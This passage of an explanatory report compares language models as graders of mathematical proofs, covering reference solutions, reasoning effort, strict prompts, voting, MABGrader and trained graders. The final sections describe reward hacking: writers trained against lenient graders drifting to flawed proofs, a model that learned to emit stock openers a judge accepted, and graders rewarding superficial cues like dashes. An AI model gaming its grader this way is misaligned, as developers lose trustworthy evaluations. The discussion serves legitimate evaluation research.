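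GPT-4o is an old model, so the mistakes in its proofs may be easier to spot than those in proofs by current systems. If so, a test built on its proofs could make weak graders look more capable than they would be at grading newer ones.

### When the grader has a reference solution

Grayzel found almost no gap between cheap and frontier graders on IMO-GradingBench. These graders received a reference solution with each proof, which is the main difference from the previous comparison. They also had general scoring instructions, but not each problem's marking scheme.

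The study tested whether each cheap grader was *non-inferior* to a frontier one, meaning that it was unlikely to be more than five percentage points worse at matching the experts' pass/fail decisions. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts 2.0 points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (90% interval −2.0 to +6.0), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched them 0.5 points more often than Opus (−3.5 to +4.5). Both passed the test against Opus and against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma-4-31B failed against both, trailing Opus by 6.0 points and Gemini by 4.5.

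The first run overstated GPT-OSS-120B's performance because it was the best of four. Averaged over all four runs, the model was 0.5 points behind Opus, still within the five-point margin after the analysis accounted for several proofs coming from the same problem. Grading 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus.

The reference solution may explain why this study did not find the gap that Naik and colleagues reported. A grader with a reference solution has much less to work out about what a correct argument needs, which should most help models that are weaker at mathematics. Grayzel gives a similar explanation.

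No experiment has isolated this effect, though, because the two studies differ in other ways. Grayzel used a pass mark of 6 instead of 7, and Naik and colleagues also used two other collections of proofs and smaller Qwen models. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting, which helps that model considerably, while Naik and colleagues' main results for open models came from lower settings. A direct test would give the same cheap and frontier graders the same proofs with and without the reference, keeping the prompt, pass mark and reasoning effort fixed.

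The grading scale in Grayzel's study may also have limited the advantage that frontier models could show. Graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so even a grader that was better at mathematics had to round a proof that deserved 4 or 5 down to a failing 1 or up to a passing 6. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three cheap graders passed on the full benchmark, 32 had an expert score of 4 or 5.

Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the graders, re-mark 25 of those 45 proofs without seeing the earlier scores, and it passed 10. The experts may have misgraded some of these, or some may be borderline cases in which a contestant cited a classical theorem without proving it. Either way, a stronger grader would not have removed all of the disagreement.

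The frontier models ranked the 200 proofs by quality slightly better than the cheap models did. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models. The cheap models reached 0.70 to 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs, but Grayzel did not run the frontier models on the full set, so their advantage may have come from the sample of 200.

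A reference does not help every weak grader. Ospanov and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-8B agreed less closely with experts on the damaged olympiad solutions in Trojan-Bench when given a reference and marking scheme. These models often failed to follow the reference and invented claims instead. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model did better. Given both aids, but with extended reasoning switched off, the 9B model's agreement with the target scores on the synthetic solutions was no better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.02, while the 27B model reached 0.36.

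Across model families, size and price again predicted agreement with the experts poorly. In a single pass with both aids, the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a kappa of 0.59 with the experts, while Gemini 3 Pro had 0.45 and Kimi-K2.5 only 0.20. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. In the main comparison, no model reached 0.70 with the aids, even after grading each solution 16 times, and the best result without them was 0.53. Small differences mean little with only 48 solutions, but these results don't support choosing the most expensive model by default.

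The ranking of cheap graders isn't stable either. When Grayzel repeated the experiment on ProofBench, Gemma went from worst of the three to best in chance-corrected agreement, and DeepSeek went from best to worst. A user who chooses the best grader on one collection may therefore choose the wrong one for another.

### The newest models as graders

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four newer models as graders in October 2026. The models had to label every step of a proof and then give a verdict, without a reference solution. The table shows balanced accuracy on whole proofs.

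| Grader | IMO-GradingBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7% | 83.1% |

Even the best of these models gets about one verdict in seven wrong when valid and flawed proofs count equally. Fable 5.1 leads on both tests, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Hard2Verify is within the variation between runs. These models also show no clear improvement over older graders. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on whole solutions in the original Hard2Verify study of 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 87.7% across the three olympiad collections.

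The prompts differ too much to conclude that grading has stopped improving. Step-by-step labelling also tends to make graders reject valid proofs, so most of a strong model's errors may be of that kind, or it may still be passing flawed proofs. The published averages combine the two errors, so a user can't tell from them which one to guard against.

The same study introduces LeanPRM-Bench, a test of 200 proofs, half of them flawed. A model wrote each proof in prose and in Lean at the same time, and Lean checked the formal version of each step. A second model filtered out failures that seemed to come only from the formal code. A grader gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly, which the four models did for 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs.

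All four mislabelled the same 26 proofs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be

200 × 0.283 × 0.197 × 0.217 × 0.247 ≈ 0.6

where the four decimals are the models' average error rates. Some proofs are harder than others for every grader, so a number above 0.6 is no surprise, but 26 is about 40 times as many.

The four models' shared errors could come from a weakness common to the strongest graders or from wrong labels. When Claude Opus 5 audited 60 steps that the pipeline had flagged in the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 26 of them sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this mostly to correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for formal reasons. Opus 5 is one of the four models, so its audit can't settle whether the models or the labels are right. Mathematicians would have to check those 26 steps to find out.

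## What more reasoning, repeated grading and training change

People can improve a grader without switching to a stronger model by letting it reason for longer, giving it stricter instructions, having it grade each proof several times or training it to grade. All of these can reduce false acceptances, but often only because the grader rejects more proofs overall, including correct ones.

### More reasoning in a single pass

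Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Kong and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at two settings, and the extra effort helped it write proofs much more than it helped it grade them.

| GPT-5.5 | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate problems proved | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Qualifying-examination problems proved | 46.1% | 48.9% |
| Pass/fail grading score | 76.0 | 76.0 |
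| Grading score with credit for reasons | 63.6 | 64.9 |

The grading scores are harmonic means of the accuracies on valid and flawed proofs. The extra reasoning slightly improved the model's stated reasons but left its verdicts about as accurate as before. Checking a proof may take less work than finding one, so the "high" setting may already provide enough reasoning. Many of the remaining errors concern how much a proof may omit, which longer reasoning doesn't settle. Both settings involve a lot of reasoning, so the comparison is little guide to how a grader that hardly reasons would perform.

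Grayzel likewise found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' pass/fail decisions on 84% of 200 olympiad solutions at both its default and high reasoning settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. But GPT-OSS-120B graded much better with more reasoning effort.

In Naik and colleagues' experiments, three gradings of the same proof agreed more often when models used more reasoning effort. This gain in consistency held for every model, but accuracy did not always improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had the highest balanced accuracy of any configuration in the main comparison, but was the least consistent of the frontier configurations. The smaller open models became both more accurate and more consistent with more effort.

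A grader can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. Suppose it accepts a certain flawed proof in 70% of passes. Three independent passes then all agree only 37% of the time. If more reasoning makes the grader accept the proof every time, agreement rises to 100%, but the error rate on that proof also rises from 70% to 100%.

Asking for a written critique does not reliably fix leniency either. QEDBench graders that wrote one still often scored proofs too generously. The critiques may have reduced the leniency, but Gonzalez and colleagues published no error rates for the runs with critiques.

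### Stricter instructions

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares three grading prompts. One is a general instruction to check each step. Another, from the Open Proof Corpus, tells the grader to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The third, the strict step-by-step prompt that Naik and colleagues also tested, requires rigorous justification of every step.

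The table shows error rates on 429 ProofBench proofs, where 6 points is a pass. Each verdict is the majority of five gradings. The rates are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and overall accuracy.

| Prompt | GPT-OSS-120B: false acceptance | GPT-OSS-120B: false rejection | Qwen3-30B: false acceptance | Qwen3-30B: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9% | 33% | 48% | 13% |
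| Open Proof Corpus | 8% | 21% | 40% | 9% |
| Strict | 0.4% | 74% | 5% | 44% |

With the strict prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepts about one of the 335 flawed proofs, but it also rejects about 69 of the 94 valid ones. Its balanced accuracy is 63%, down from 85% with the Open Proof Corpus prompt. Qwen3-30B's balanced accuracy is about 75% with either prompt, because the strict one replaces false acceptances with false rejections.

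The strict prompt can still be worthwhile when valid proofs are rare. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are valid, Qwen3-30B with the Open Proof Corpus prompt accepts about 424 proofs, of which 11% are valid. With the strict prompt, it accepts about 76, of which 37% are valid, but it rejects 22 of the 50 valid proofs, compared with about 4 under the Open Proof Corpus prompt.

The error-finding prompts from Naik and colleagues' automated search vary just as widely. One tells the grader to demand justification for every non-trivial claim, and another tells it to look only for false lemmas. With these two prompts, the grader reached opposite verdicts on 51% of the proofs.

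The "proof repair" prompt from the same search tells the grader to reject any proof that needs a specific change. A grader that would otherwise fill a gap silently has to write down the missing material as a repair, and a reader can then judge whether that material is routine or contains the main idea. The prompt does not make this distinction, so the grader can also reject a proof that needs only a trivial repair.

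### Combining several prompts

Each strict prompt rejected too many valid proofs to work alone, so Naik and colleagues ran a second automated search for a combination of prompts that would grade both valid and invalid proofs well. The resulting grader calls the same model twelve times and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it.

Five of the calls use the same general grading prompt. The other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one for checking the conditions of every theorem or one for comparing what the proof shows with what the problem requires. Even if all five general calls accept a proof, it still needs at least three of the specialised calls to accept it to pass.

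Several of these prompts explicitly allow small gaps. Under the sceptical prompt from the first search, the grader must reject a proof if it has any doubt about a step. The prompt that replaced it requires the grader to search hard for flaws but accept whatever a reasonable mathematician would accept. None of the final twelve calls uses the proof repair prompt.

The combination raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. On IMO-GradingBench, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of valid ones. GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs but rejected more than 14% of the valid ones.

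The search tuned the prompts on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so the results on that collection may be somewhat inflated. But the search used only GPT-OSS-120B, and the other three open models also improved.

The variety of prompts mattered more than the number of calls. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked no better than an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times was less accurate and less consistent than combining different prompts, even though the team chose the most favourable voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results.

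### When every pass must accept

In unanimous voting, also called pessimistic verification, a model grades a proof several times, and the proof is accepted only if every grading accepts it. Most gradings may miss a subtle flaw, but one that catches it is enough to reject the proof. Mahdavi and colleagues report that when they sampled several gradings of a flawed proof, at least one often found the mistake.

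If a grader accepts a proof with probability p in each pass, and the passes are independent, it accepts the proof in all k passes with probability

p × p × … × p = p^k

If a grader accepts a flawed proof half the time, the proof has about a 0.4% chance of passing eight independent gradings. Requiring all eight passes also rejects more valid proofs, because a proof that passes a single grading 95% of the time passes all eight only 66% of the time.

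Kong and colleagues trained a grader and measured the effect of running it eight times on each proof. The middle column shows what would happen if a proof's chance of being accepted depended only on whether it was valid, and all runs were independent.

| | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | under 0.001% | 15.0% |
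| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

Accuracy on flawed proofs rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while accuracy on valid ones fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. Both changes are far smaller than they would be if the passes were independent, so the passes must mostly give the same verdicts.

These figures fit a simple model in which the grader always accepts 15% of the flawed proofs and accepts each of the others 9.4% of the time. It would then accept 23% of the flawed proofs in an average pass, but it would accept almost none of the others in all eight passes. About two thirds of the false acceptances in any one pass would be proofs that the grader accepts every time, so extra passes would not catch them.

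About 1.3 independent passes would have had the same effect on the flawed proofs (log(0.15)/log(0.23)), and about 1.1 on the valid proofs.

The test set had only 94 proofs. The percentages are consistent with 34 valid proofs and 60 flawed ones. If that was the split, the extra passes caught about five more flawed proofs and rejected about one more valid proof. That is still a good trade-off if using eight times the computation is acceptable. A grader whose verdicts on valid proofs vary more from pass to pass would reject more of them.

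Using different models for the grading passes makes the verdicts less alike, but they still overlap. Grayzel combined the verdicts of the three inexpensive models on the 1,000 olympiad solutions. The published figures imply these error rates.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of the three models | 16% | 9% |
| All three must accept | 7% | 22% |

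If the models' errors were independent, all three would accept only about 3 of the 659 flawed proofs. They accepted 45.

The voting rules were nearly tied in overall agreement with experts. This contradicted Grayzel's initial expectation that majority vote would be the safest rule, and a later prediction that unanimity would match the experts most often on 600 further solutions. On those 600 solutions, 86% of the proofs that passed unanimously were valid, compared with 78% of those that passed by majority. Unanimity is therefore the better choice when accepting a flawed proof is worse than rejecting a valid one.

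### Majority votes and defended scores

Taking the majority vote of repeated grades makes a grader more accurate on proofs it usually judges correctly and less accurate on proofs it usually misjudges. If it accepts a flawed proof in 30% of independent passes, a majority of five accepts that proof 16% of the time, but if it accepts the proof in 70% of passes, the majority accepts it 84% of the time.

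Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 had critical errors and came from a much weaker model, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Taking the majority of five gradings helped little, and giving GPT-5 a reference solution did not eliminate the mistakes either.

The same pattern appears in scores out of 7. Ospanov and colleagues had models grade the damaged olympiad solutions in Trojan-Bench using three methods: grading once, grading 16 times and taking the most frequent score, and MABGrader, a procedure of their own. All three used the reference solution and marking scheme. The table shows the score bias.

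| Grader | One pass | Majority of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

Voting across sixteen grading passes left the bias almost unchanged. The team had set the models to vary little between passes, which limited how much voting could change the result. But voting would not remove a systematic bias even if the passes varied more.

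MABGrader makes the model consider scores that it would not have chosen. It works as follows:

1. For each score from 0 to 7, the model writes a justification for giving the proof that score.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates the fairness of each score and its justification from 1 to 5.
3. The procedure spends its remaining ratings on scores that look promising or that the judge has rated only a few times. It makes 16 ratings in all.

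The third step treats grading as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it next tests the score g with the largest value of

(average rating of g) + c√(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is the number of times the judge has already rated g, and c controls how much the procedure favours scores with few ratings. Ospanov and colleagues used c = 0.25.

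Arguing for a low score may force the model to look for faults it would otherwise miss, which would explain why the generous graders became less generous. Qwen3.5-27B overcorrected and became too harsh. Individual scores also remained inaccurate, with a root-mean-square error of 2.0 to 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 points between the two experts.

MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the model bases its justifications and ratings on them. It therefore can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

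### Training a grader

Kong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a grader, having it grade many proofs and rewarding it for good gradings. They added one component at a time and tested each version on the 94 proofs described above. The last column gives d′, which is calculated from the two accuracies and measures how well a grader separates valid proofs from flawed ones, whatever its cut-off.

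| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.7 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.8 |
| Reward for the right reason too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 1.0 |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 1.0 |
| Added valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 1.6 |
| Eight unanimous passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 1.9 |
| *GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison* | *63.2%* | *80.0%* | *1.2* |

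Rewarding only the verdict mainly made the grader stricter. It caught more flawed proofs but rejected more valid ones, and d′ barely changed.

The next version's reward also depended on how well its reasons matched the experts' analysis, scored on VerifierBench's partial-credit scale. Accuracy on flawed proofs rose by almost five points without any loss on valid ones. The gain is only about three proofs, so it could be due to chance.

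The team then expanded the set of expert-labeled proofs to about 2,000. They had deliberately chosen difficult proofs, most of which turned out to be flawed. A grader trained on such a set can earn reward just by rejecting more often. This one did so, rejecting over 40% of the valid proofs, while its ability to tell valid proofs from flawed ones (d′) stayed the same.

Adding valid proofs produced the largest improvement. The models that had written the flawed proofs revised them using the experts' suggested corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 then checked the revisions, which gave about 1,200 new valid examples. These proofs probably resemble the flawed ones closely, so the grader could not tell them apart by general appearance. But their labels came from models instead of experts, so the trained grader may miss some of the same errors those models miss.

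The trained grader did better than GPT-5.5-xhigh even with a single pass, although it started from a much weaker model. Training on the same kind of proofs and the same experts' standards gave it an advantage. The 94 proofs were new to it, but the problems may not have been. The system also gives the grader a reference solution, so these results don't show how well it would grade proofs of unsolved problems.

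A grader rewarded only for matching the expert's score can invent a flaw in a bad proof and still get full reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws the grader listed were really in the proof and whether they justified the score. This check became part of the grader's reward. Unlike Kong and colleagues' comparison, it doesn't need an expert's analysis of every proof. The average quality rating of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The ratings came from the checking model itself, so they may overstate the improvement.

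### Better judgement or just a higher standard

Other training experiments mostly changed how strict the grader was. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it for matching the human verdict. They tested it on a separate set of harder competition proofs, few of which were valid. With the Open Proof Corpus prompt, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were valid from 23% to 54%. But the untrained model reached 58% with a strict prompt, so training achieved about as much as changing the instructions, though it also made the choice of prompt matter much less.

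The team also used the grader on solutions to problems with known final answers, half of them right and half wrong. A solution with a wrong answer can't be valid, so accepting one is always an error. The figures imply the following acceptance rates.

| Qwen3-30B | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 44% |
| After training | 17% | 10% |

The trained grader accepted far fewer solutions, whether their final answers were right or wrong. The share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the variation between runs, so the grader did not get clearly better at avoiding wrong answers. Some of the newly rejected solutions may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, in which case rejecting them was correct. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the grader probably learned to spot missing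 justifications and set a better cut-off, without getting much better at checking the mathematics.

Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen models to imitate gradings of solutions with planted errors. When the 9-billion-parameter model had a reference solution and marking scheme, training reduced its score bias from +3.23 to +0.27 and raised its agreement with the target scores from 0.02 to 0.35, measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance. Without these aids, the 27-billion-parameter model's bias went from −3.40 to +0.21, but its kappa rose only from −0.11 to 0.06. After training, the larger model's unaided scores were about right on average but barely helped to tell better solutions from worse ones.

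Kong and colleagues' grader did get better at separating valid proofs from flawed ones. Their training differed in several ways, including harder examples, rewards for correct reasons and the repaired proofs. No study has compared these kinds of training on the same model and proofs.

### Training proof writers against a grader

Developers also use graders to train models that write proofs, rewarding the model for each proof the grader accepts. A lenient grader accepts some flawed proofs, so the model gets the same reward for them as for valid ones.

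Suppose that each round of such training makes the writer produce each kind of proof in proportion to how often the grader accepted it. Suppose also that the grader always accepts 79% of valid proofs and 15% of flawed ones, roughly as Kong and colleagues' trained grader did, and accepts the rest only occasionally. Over many rounds, the writer would come to produce only the proofs that the grader always accepts, including the flawed ones.

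| Valid proofs before training | Valid proofs after many rounds | Grader's acceptance rate after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 100% |
| 5% | 22% | 100% |

Training helps in both cases until the grader accepts every proof. On the harder problems, 78% of the final proofs are flawed, but the grader accepts them on every pass, so requiring a unanimous vote would not remove them.

Real training can lead a writer to produce new kinds of proofs as well as change the mix of existing ones. Results would be better than these figures if the writer learned to prove more theorems, and worse if it found new ways to satisfy the grader without proving anything.

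*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes an extreme case of a model exploiting its grader during training on problems with checkable answers. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judging model often accepted these as correct answers. A proof grader would probably notice a missing proof, but subtler tricks could be harder to catch.

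Graders may even learn from their training data to rely on features unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a crude rule for the Open Proof Corpus that ignores the mathematics. It rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof that contains a line of three dashes, and rejects the rest. The rule matched 65% of the human verdicts, more than GPT-4.1 did, because models often failed at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the valid proofs, used dashes to separate sections. A grader trained on these verdicts could learn to reward the dashes, which could then lead a model trained to score well with that grader to add them.

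*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that training against a model grader can also succeed. DeepSeek used its grader's scores to reward a proof writer, which reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. As the writer improved, DeepSeek kept retraining the grader on new proofs that were hard to grade. The result doesn't show how a more lenient grader would have affected the writer. Researchers could measure this by training two copies of the same writer, one against a lenient grader and one against a more accurate one, and having experts mark the proofs of both.
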